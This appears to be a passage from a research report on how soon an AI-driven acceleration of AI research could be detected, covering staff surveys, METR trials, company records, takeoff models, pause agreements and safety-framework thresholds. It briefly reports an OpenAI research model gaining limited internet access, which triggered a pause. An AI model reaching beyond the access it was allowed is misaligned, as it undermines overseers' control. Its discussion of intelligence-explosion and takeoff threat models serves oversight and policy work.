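| Labour uplift | Software speed-up | Overall pace if s is one half | Overall pace if s is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Sustaining a doubled pace takes even more uplift, because the easy ideas run out twice as fast while the human workforce grows no faster than before. Cotra guesses that Anthropic now needs about a tenfold uplift.

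By this arithmetic, measuring labour directly would give earlier notice than benchmark scores. An uplift of 2 could stay hidden in benchmark scores for almost four years, but a direct measurement with a standard error of 20% would detect it immediately, because a doubling is nearly four standard errors from no change. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the uplift on the estimated pace of progress. Estimates of 4 and 12 differ by a factor of three, but the paces they imply differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

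Extra labour may speed up progress less than a square root implies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula, in which the elasticity of substitution measures how easily labour can replace experiments. Cotra's assumption corresponds to an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, with equal weights, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software progress, and overall progress would speed up by at most half to two-thirds. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought the time experiments take was the main constraint, and one described an existing backlog. If they are right, staff could truthfully report an enormous uplift while benchmark scores rose hardly any faster than before.

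### What staff say about their own speed

Surveys are the quickest measure, since a company can ask its staff about a model in the week they start using it. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers reported a median speed-up of 2 times from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and a geometric mean of 4 times from Mythos in April. By the autumn, the speed-up reported in informal polls was about 12 times. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the overall pace of progress was about 1.2 times normal in February, 1.5 to 1.7 times in April and more than 2 times in the autumn.

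Few outsiders took these figures at face value. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, put the true uplift in the spring at about 1.6, which Todd converted to an overall pace of 1.2. One problem is that the question is ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* spells out a strict reading, in which a fourfold uplift means the company would be just as happy to lose AI altogether if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passed. Respondents may have had something looser in mind. If AI makes half of someone's work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the true uplift is only 1.8, but they will remember the tenfold gain.

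The samples are also small. In a survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. One changed answer would shift either result by more than five percentage points. In its review of the February survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

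A steady bias would matter less. If staff always overstate their uplift by the same factor, a reported rise from 2 to 4 still means that their uplift doubled. But Anthropic would have to keep asking the same people the same question, and the three figures are a median, a geometric mean and the result of an informal poll.

The sceptics also forecast poorly. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected a speed-up this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's later estimate of about 2. Part of that difference may come from causes other than AI, which a survey about AI would not measure.

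### Trials that time people's work

Self-reports can be wrong even about whether AI speeds people up or slows them down. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do some of their tasks with AI and some without, assigned at random. According to Kwa (2026), the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, so they overestimated its effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's April figure by the same factor would still leave an uplift of 2.7, but there is no particular reason to expect different people using much better models to overestimate by the same amount.

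Such a trial doesn't have to be huge. If the times for similar tasks typically vary by a factor of 2.7, about 60 tasks in each group would measure the uplift with a standard error of roughly 20%. It is harder to find people willing to work without AI. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026) on its follow-up study, newer models did speed developers up, but some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Many also ran several agents at once, so the time spent on one task was no longer a good measure of their speed. METR concluded that the true gain was probably larger than the measured gain. This bias grows as AI improves, which makes such trials less reliable as a warning of acceleration.

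METR has since tried a study design in which all participants use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

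The pilot compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI. METR could multiply the gains from a series of such comparisons, but the errors would multiply too. Making a script run faster is also an unusually well-defined research task with a numerical result. METR published the result on 30 November 2026, nearly fourteen months after the onset at Anthropic. Future rounds could come within weeks of a model's release, but anyone testing public models will still be behind the companies.

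### Tests of research judgement

Another approach, which doesn't depend on people's working habits, is to test whether a model can do the thinking that research requires. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments. The model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs it. Each of the eight open-ended tasks is limited to 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. The score is a compute multiplier, so a model that reaches an expert's result with half the expert's computing power scores 2.

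Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before. That rate implies that the best model in December still needed about four times as much compute as the best expert attempt.

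This looks like a clear trend break, two months after METR's onset date for Anthropic. But when Jaffe and Sherburn measured the same models by their final performance on the tasks, they found no break, with a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout. Both results can be true if extra compute brings ever smaller gains near top performance on a task, because a slightly better final result then corresponds to a very large saving in compute. Which measure to watch depends on whether experiments are what holds research back. An analyst who chose the measure with the break after seeing both results would be overstating the evidence.

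Cotra's formula leaves out the effect of choosing experiments well, which gets more out of the available compute. If the multiplier carries over to real research, a factor of 2.3 would speed up software progress by a factor of about 1.5 under the square-root rule, even with no change in labour, but only where companies let models choose the experiments. Scores on a test of this kind can therefore rise before actual research speeds up, so such a test can serve as an early signal, although this one came late, mainly because someone had to build it first.

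Choosing which problem to work on is a different skill. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and checked how closely their research proposals matched what scientists published in 2026. The models found similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. A good idea that nobody pursued would also score poorly on this test. Anthropic has built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answers. Human researchers agree with those answers only about 77% of the time, and with so few pairs the sampling error is about four percentage points, so only a large improvement would stand out.

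### Records from inside the companies

Companies collect some evidence automatically. The best-known example is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports an eightfold rise in merged code per person. Kwa, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, tried to work out what the rise implies for labour uplift.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up only their coding. If coding and other work combine in the same way as labour and experiments do in Cotra's model, producing eight times as much code means an uplift of √8, or 2.8. The uplift depends surprisingly little on how they combine. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers need plenty of other work to make use of extra code, so they would cut coding to about 17% of their time. They would then have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much, for an uplift of 2.7. With an elasticity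 of 2, they would spend 83% of their time coding, at not quite five times the old speed, for an uplift of 2.9.

Applying the square root twice, once for Kwa's step and once for Cotra's, gives a rough history of the pace at Anthropic.

| Quarter | Code per person, relative to 2021–24 | Implied labour uplift | Implied overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.1–1.2 |
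| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.3–1.5 |

The implied pace for late 2025 is only slightly above normal, which fits METR's view that other causes drove much of the early acceleration. Even the latest figure is well below a doubling, though it excludes any help with tasks other than coding.

The main doubt is whether the new code is worth as much as the old. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing eight by the central estimate of 1.83 lowers the uplift to about 2.1. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, much of which adds little to research. Kwa settles on an uplift of around 2.5 and reports that a colleague thinks one metric can't support such a firm conclusion. Padding explains the level of output better than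 its growth, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the baseline.

OpenAI's records also show a rapid change. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that by mid-August agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, whereas before June they had done less work in total than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. Willison (2026) notes that this figure was about $150 until July and then rose sharply, probably because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending jumps when a new model arrives, whether or not the model speeds up research. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, and OpenAI warns that the pace of research will increasingly depend on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

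Agents' success rate on real tasks is closer to what matters. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI's results are more mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

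*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the companies' internal time horizons at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Time horizons estimated from benchmark scores for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

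These horizons are short partly because they require 80% success. If one request in ten is impossible as stated, agents have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, they can't reliably reach 80% at any task length. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead.

The trend matters more than the gap for detecting an acceleration. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations implied. This is a reason to doubt that a steep benchmark trend means equally fast progress in research. But the finding covers only four months at one company, and METR found the acceleration at a different company. The measure may also understate progress, because OpenAI's researchers give agents harder and more open-ended work as the agents improve, so a two-hour task in October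 may be messier than one in June.

Outsiders depend on what each company chooses to publish. A second report from OpenAI, in November, covers agent use, researchers' views, code, experiments and an internal version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny reports that the Anthropic evidence METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Estimates of algorithmic progress would measure the middle step of Cotra's calculation directly, so nobody would have to guess what labour is worth. Anthropic was also monitoring itself for signs of acceleration by early 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some results of that monitoring among the non-public evidence.

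### Revenue and compute prices

Market data can be published without a company's permission. Todd considers revenue the hardest measure to game, because customers pay only for AI that does something for them. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

AI companies' combined revenue can grow faster each year even when no single company's growth rate rises. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue usually grows 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Anthropic's revenue did grow at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, but Todd doubted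 that there was enough compute to sustain that rate. Revenue also comes after a company has released a model and customers have adopted it, so it is weak evidence of how fast the next model is coming.

Compute prices could react sooner. Todd argues that the price of a chip should move towards the value of the work that AI can do on it. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so its price could rise a lot if AI comes to replace skilled staff. Prices had been falling about 30% a year, but in the four months before Todd wrote in spring 2026, they rose 30%, leaving them nearly 50% above the old trend.

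Anyone can follow these prices daily, but they can rise without any change in the pace of research, for example because of a chip shortage, a popular coding tool or investors' belief in an acceleration. They are most useful for detecting a change in demand that other evidence can then explain.

### Do several weak signals make a strong one?

The table shows when the signals for the acceleration at Anthropic existed and when the public could see them.

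| Signal | Existed | Public | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code per person, 2.5 times the baseline | January 2026 | By July 2026 | Too high |
| Staff report a speed-up of 2 | February 2026 | Early 2026 | Too high |
| Staff report a speed-up of 4 | April 2026 | April 2026 | Too high |
| Rising compute prices | Spring 2026 | At once | Either way |
| Faster gains in choosing experiments | From December 2025, once someone tests for it | October 2026 | Depends on the measure |

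Several signals were therefore pointing the right way by April, seven months before METR's assessment. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend combining imperfect signals like these instead of looking for a single definitive one. How much that helps depends on whether the signals go wrong together. If k signals are equally noisy and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

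k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five signals with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2.

Surveys and code output probably share errors, because people who are enthusiastic about AI use it more, produce more code with it and rate it more highly. A randomised trial removes this bias but tends to underestimate AI's benefit when people keep the tasks it helps with most out of the trial. Internal success rates may also err low. Measures that err in opposite directions at least put bounds on the answer, which three that all err high can't do.

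An early signal can shorten the wait for confirmation by raising the probability of an acceleration before the benchmark evidence arrives. In the standard example, each release after a doubling adds about 0.5 to the log odds of an acceleration. Suppose staff are certain to report a fourfold gain if progress has sped up, and have a one-in-three chance of reporting it if it hasn't. Their report then triples the odds, about as much as two releases would, which saves about four months. The saving grows to about nine months if the code figures triple the odds again and their errors are independent of those in the staff report, but it stays close to four if the same enthusiasm explains both.

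Outsiders could have gained, at a fair guess, four months' notice in spring 2026, and people inside the company could have gained more. Whether they could have is a matter of judgement. Todd looked at most of the public evidence at the time and still found the case for acceleration unproven.

Measures of the research process are more useful for finding the cause. Low uplift rules out AI as the main reason for a speed-up, as it did in 2024. High uplift doesn't prove that AI is the main reason, because research compute or hiring may have grown at the same time. But Tadepalli's dispute with METR is at least about quantities that Anthropic could publish.

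Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They think companies are best placed to track this, and that outsiders working from indirect signs would do far worse. But a company that is the only one to publish such figures may help its competitors or attract regulation, so they suggest that companies agree on common measures, or that governments arrange for companies to share the data.

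## How much of an acceleration could pass before confirmation

In the standard example, a CUSUM takes about ten months to detect a doubled pace, and outsiders took thirteen months to publish an assessment of the doubled pace at Anthropic. Whether these delays are too long depends on how long an AI-driven acceleration would last. Published estimates range from a few months to several decades, and some sceptics expect no runaway acceleration.

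### How long it might last

Researchers call this period the takeoff. It runs roughly from when AI does much of the work of AI research to when AI is far beyond human ability. The fastest versions involve a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI software develops still better software fast enough that progress keeps speeding up without more chips.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how much research effort it has taken to improve AI algorithms, and concluded that the feedback from AI improving AI research could outweigh diminishing returns. They also considered two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the large amount of computing power that many experiments need. They found possible ways around both, but nobody has yet shown that these work at full scale.

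Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model starts when AI can do all of AI research. The outcome depends on three uncertain inputs: how much this automation speeds up software progress at first, how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and how far software is from its ultimate limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

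If AI progress tripled in speed, so that three years of progress happened in one, the change would be easier to detect than a doubling. By Siegmund's approximation, a CUSUM tuned to detect a doubling would signal a tripling after about two releases, or four months, when a third of that year would have passed.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and others) describes a faster scenario, in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also maintains a forecasting model that covers a similar stretch. The stretch runs from the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats the best human experts at virtually everything. *Agreements Have a Clock*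 (Gan, 2026) reports that the model's median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, with 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Others expect a slower takeoff. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* cites an earlier estimate by Davidson, a median of 2.9 years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy, where higher output also funds more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which modelled growth becomes infinite.

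*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) runs four scenarios that differ only in the strength of the feedback. The scenarios are illustrative, because the available data don't yet determine the inputs.

| Estimate | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI beats the best programmers | Superintelligence | About 9 months |
| AI Futures Project's model | Automated Coder | TED-AI | Medians of 9 to 18 months |
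| Davidson's earlier estimate | 20% of cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks | 2.9 years (80% interval 0.8 to 12.5) |
| Burtsev, strongest feedback | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | 5 months |
| Burtsev, weakest feedback | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | 53 years |

These lengths are hard to compare with a detection delay, because the pace of progress may rise well before their starting point. The relevant time starts when progress first becomes noticeably faster. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, human-level AI becomes superintelligence in five months, but under the same equations the pace of progress has already doubled nearly two years before human-level AI arrives. An analyst who needed ten months to confirm the doubling would still have about a year left before human-level AI.

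### The case against an explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the feedback is far too weak for an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026), he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His reasons include sharply diminishing returns and the exponentially growing resources that companies need to keep up the present pace. Better AI may be needed merely to keep progress from slowing.

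Burtsev's model gives a way to express this claim. It contains a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic:

R = χa / σ.

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next model after testing and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Each gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, and the effects die away if R is below 1.

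A loop that needs to be five to ten times stronger has an R of 0.1 to 0.2. Each gain leads to another that is a tenth to a fifth as large, and so on. Together, the later gains add only 11–25% to the first. With a loop this weak, no explosion would occur even if confirmation took years.

Other arguments support the same conclusion. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to their own development, but that friction will cancel out much of the benefit because adding agents and computing power also adds waste and repetition. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks people will remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that someone can clearly specify, because much of the work lies between those tasks and is hard to define. He cites software companies where AI writes almost all the code. They ship somewhat faster, but it is unclear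 whether their users are better off.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises a more technical objection to the models that predict explosions. The standard model measures research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models. If that is wrong, a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher would help much less than the model predicts.

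The time each cycle takes also limits an explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time falls rapidly toward zero. Burtsev finds a similar limit. If R is 2 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, its effects can at most double every six months, however much computing power a company has. If R is 1.1, doubling takes at least three and a half years. A ten-month detection delay would cover fewer than two six-month generations.

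METR's finding at Anthropic came six weeks after Naam's article and weakens its argument that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. The finding doesn't undermine the article's main argument, because research can speed up while R stays below 1. AI can double the speed of research without each doubling leading to another. On the other hand, Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

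Benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement. Burtsev shows that a system with an R slightly above 1 initially looks like ordinary acceleration, and that a large research budget can produce fast progress with an R below 1. Telling these cases apart requires estimates of χ, a and σ over several generations of models. So an analyst could confirm that AI had doubled the pace of progress and still not know whether an explosion would follow.

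### An illustrative takeoff of 18 months

Gan's equations show how much progress could happen during the delay if the feedback is strong. They describe a capability index, F, which rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. Progress speeds up for two reasons. Computing power doubles every six months, but returns diminish, so this alone doubles the pace only once a year. Better models also make research more productive, and the same computing power produces ten times as much progress at the end as at the start. After t months, the pace relative to the start is therefore

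2^(t/12) × 10^F.

Gan scales the equations so that the whole takeoff lasts 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed the growth rates, and the numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Month | Pace relative to the start | Share of the index covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 7 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 21% |
| 13 | 4.7 | 35% |
| 15 | 7.4 | 49% |
| 17 | 15 | 75% |
| 18 | 28 | 100% |

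The pace has doubled by about month 7. If analysts confirm this three months later, as fast as the rule that Ho and colleagues simulated, confirmation comes at month 10, when AI has covered 21% of the index and 8 months are left. If confirmation takes ten months, it comes at month 17, with 75% covered and 1 month left. If it takes thirteen months, as at Anthropic, it comes two months after the takeoff.

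AI covers more of the index with each month of delay because progress keeps getting faster. It covers 2.6% in the first month after the doubling, 15% in the tenth, and another quarter in the final month. The seven extra months of delay therefore account for 54% of the index but only 39% of the takeoff's duration.

The risk may be even more concentrated at the end. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the risk of catastrophe falls in the second half of the index, which takes about three months. Under that assumption, about 7% of the total risk has passed if an analyst confirms the doubling at month 10, and over half has passed if they confirm it at month 17.

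The length of the takeoff matters as much as the delay. The next table shows the same equations refitted to a shorter and a longer takeoff.

| Length of takeoff | Pace has doubled by | After a 3-month delay | After a 10-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Month 4 | 47% covered, 2 months left | Takeoff over |
| 18 months | Month 7 | 21% covered, 8 months left | 75% covered, 1 month left |
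| 36 months | Month 10 | 7% covered, 23 months left | 14% covered, 16 months left |

In a 36-month takeoff, ten months of delay are affordable. In a 9-month takeoff, even the fast rule leaves only two months.

The ten-month delay used in the 18-month case is somewhat too long, because it comes from a CUSUM set to detect a single doubling, and here the pace keeps rising, so evidence builds up faster. Suppose ECI scores rise in proportion to Gan's index, starting at 2.5 points per release, and new records arrive every two months with the usual noise. The average CUSUM would then pass its threshold at the third release after the doubling, around month 13. By then, 35% of the index would have been covered and 5 months would remain. But a CUSUM signal is weaker than confirmation, and the calculation assumes that every model is released as soon as it exists.

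AI that can replace a company's software engineers would already have been speeding up research for a while, so an analyst might notice some of the speedup before month 0. But people may want to prepare for something that arrives before TED-AI, which would leave them less time.

### Forecasts after METR's report

Forecasters who had thought hard about takeoff did not expect what METR found. On 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. This is defined as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

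Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) used METR's report to calculate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Kokotajlo's August model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The speed-up was also about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

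They reached these dates by several methods, which imply very different amounts of warning. The last column measures time from 5 November 2026, when METR published its assessment.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Months after METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | 3 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of models' skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 | 8–10 |
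| Extrapolation of how much research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | About 13 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | About 20 |

The earliest date partly reflects how the forecasters filtered their model. The predictions moved later when they also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the earlier data make the recent growth look less steep. The straight-line methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their predictions could be too late. On the other hand, staff may overstate how much faster they work.

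The forecasters may have been right to change their minds so quickly, because their 4% probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 came from a model and left out the chance that the model was wrong. That chance deserves much more weight after such a surprise. If 4% had been their full belief, and METR's evidence were ten times as likely under a speed-up that large as under a smaller one, the new probability would be only 29%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion, so the revised model may have a similar flaw.

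The revised forecasts also depend heavily on METR's estimate, which was the single biggest reason given for the revision, so they are not an independent check on it. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration at Anthropic, AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of less than 1.5, and the dates based on 1.7 would be later.

### Time to respond

Confirmation is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. In the 18-month example, confirmation at month 10 leaves eight months. A company that needs one month to act would have seven months left afterward, but a government that needs a year to pass a law would be too late. Confirmation at month 17 leaves one month, so only a response that takes days or weeks would help.

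OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show what one company can do in that time. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. A central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

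Stopping the computers is therefore quick, and deciding to stop probably takes most of the time. The September pause followed a specific incident that people could recognise without a trend test. A board of directors would have much more to argue about with an estimate like METR's, because its interval is wide. Both pauses were also short, and it would be harder to keep one going for months while competitors continued.

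Countries have an additional problem, which is the main subject of Gan's paper. Suppose the United States and China both agree to pause, and the country that is behind secretly starts again. The leader can respond in time only if

detection delay + time to restart < time the follower needs to catch up.

In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started a secret programme at the beginning of the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a programme that starts later runs faster. One started after a year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one started after two years in 5.7. Monitoring that detects a violation within ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but could be too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

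A slow response also shortens the agreement. If the leader can restart at once, the two countries in Gan's model have reason to keep cooperating for 18.9 months. This falls to 14.8 months if restarting takes one month, and to 10.9 if it takes two, so each month of response time reduces the period of cooperation by about four months. The exact numbers depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the follower's catch-up time gets shorter whatever the payoffs are.

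### Early action and false alarms

People can gain time by acting before confirmation, but they will then sometimes act for nothing. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. If a needless response costs C and a justified one brings a net gain of G, it pays to respond when the probability of an acceleration is above

C / (C + G).

Suppose a pause does 1 unit of harm if the acceleration is not real and 4 units of good if it is. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a real acceleration is above 20%. If that probability starts at 10%, one alarm from the rule that Ho and colleagues simulated raises it to 23%, which is just enough to justify a pause but too low to count as confirmation.

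The formula leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. A quick rule signals three months after the pace doubles but gives a false alarm in 38% of the cases without an acceleration, while a strict rule takes ten months and gives a false alarm in 1% of them. In 1,000 cases, of which 100 are real accelerations, both rules detect all 100, but the quick rule produces 342 false alarms and the strict one 9.

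Suppose each false alarm does 1 unit of harm. A response to a real acceleration brings a benefit of B units times the share of the capability index still ahead, because nobody can prepare for progress that has already happened. The shares come from the illustrative takeoffs.

| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Index still ahead under the quick rule | 79% | 93% |
| Index still ahead under the strict rule | 25% | 86% |
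| Extra benefit of the quick rule over 100 accelerations | 54B | 7.5B |
| Cost of its extra false alarms | 333 | 333 |
| The quick rule is better if B is above | 6 | 44 |

In a fast takeoff, acting early is worthwhile if the benefit of a fully timely response is more than about six times the harm of a needless one. In the slower takeoff, the benefit has to be 44 times the harm, because waiting loses so little. People who disagree about early action may therefore disagree mostly about how long the takeoff will last, even if they accept the same benchmark data and dislike false alarms equally.

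The result changes if the company responds to a first alarm with an outside audit that costs a tenth as much as a pause. The extra false alarms would then cost 33 units instead of 333, and B would have to be only a tenth as large. An audit achieves less than a pause, but it shortens the wait for better evidence, and the company can still pause if the audit confirms the alarm.

This calculation omits two problems. People may ignore a real alarm after several false ones, and some people may benefit from a false alarm. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A claim of rapid self-improvement can attract investors, so a company's announcement is weaker evidence than the data behind it.

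### Thresholds that wait for the evidence

Some company safety policies include thresholds that can be confirmed only after a delay. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model could reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement either by acting as a superhuman research scientist or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI labelled the second criterion a lagging indicator.

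In the 18-month example, the pace reaches five times its starting level just after month 13. If "several months" means three, the condition is met only after month 16, when AI has covered 64% of the index and less than two months of the takeoff remain. Measurement and debate would delay confirmation further. In the 36-month version, the condition is met after about 24 months, with 22% covered and nearly 12 months left. Both dates could be somewhat earlier, because OpenAI compared the pace with 2024, and progress would already be faster than that when the takeoff began.

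Requiring the speed-up to be sustained prevents false alarms from a single model that does well by chance. But it also causes the longest delay when delay is most harmful. OpenAI's framework partly made up for this with its other condition, which was based on what a model could do, and with a lower "High" level for AI that helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. A company could check both without waiting for a trend.

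One level in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 applied when developers had used AI to accelerate AI development and progress had become substantially faster than its historical rate. The framework set no numerical threshold or minimum duration, so the company could act on its first convincing evidence, but it could also keep debating what "substantially" means.

The choice of historical rate matters a lot here because the frontier trend became much steeper in 2024. Progress in 2025 was already substantially faster than the older rate, so with that baseline the company would have had to rule out AI as the cause to stay below the level. If the newer rate is the baseline, a further doubling would have to show up before the company could reach the level. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, allows Anthropic to act on a speed-up that it expects but has not yet observed.

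### Proposals for acting sooner

Lifland and colleagues made the most urgent proposal, calling for companies to pause or slow frontier development at once, ideally across the whole industry and then through an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe, though they admitted that their post might contain modelling errors because they had published it quickly. If they are right about 2027, a year spent confirming the acceleration would use up most of the warning time. Someone who shares Naam's view of the feedback loop would think the same pause gives up a lot for little benefit.

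Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance on what evidence would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI that completes several-week software projects on its own or AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. This removes one source of delay, because officials won't have to start arguing about what counts as evidence after it arrives. They compare this with military planning, where officials prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. In the 18-month example, a yearly review held just before the doubling at month 7 would not happen again until month 19, after the example ends.

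The second trigger depends on information that only the companies have. Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its research work is at each of several levels of automation, and Narayanan notes that the share at the highest level is still zero. If every company published such a chart monthly, using the same definitions, outsiders could see a trigger approaching and rely less on benchmark scores to infer it.

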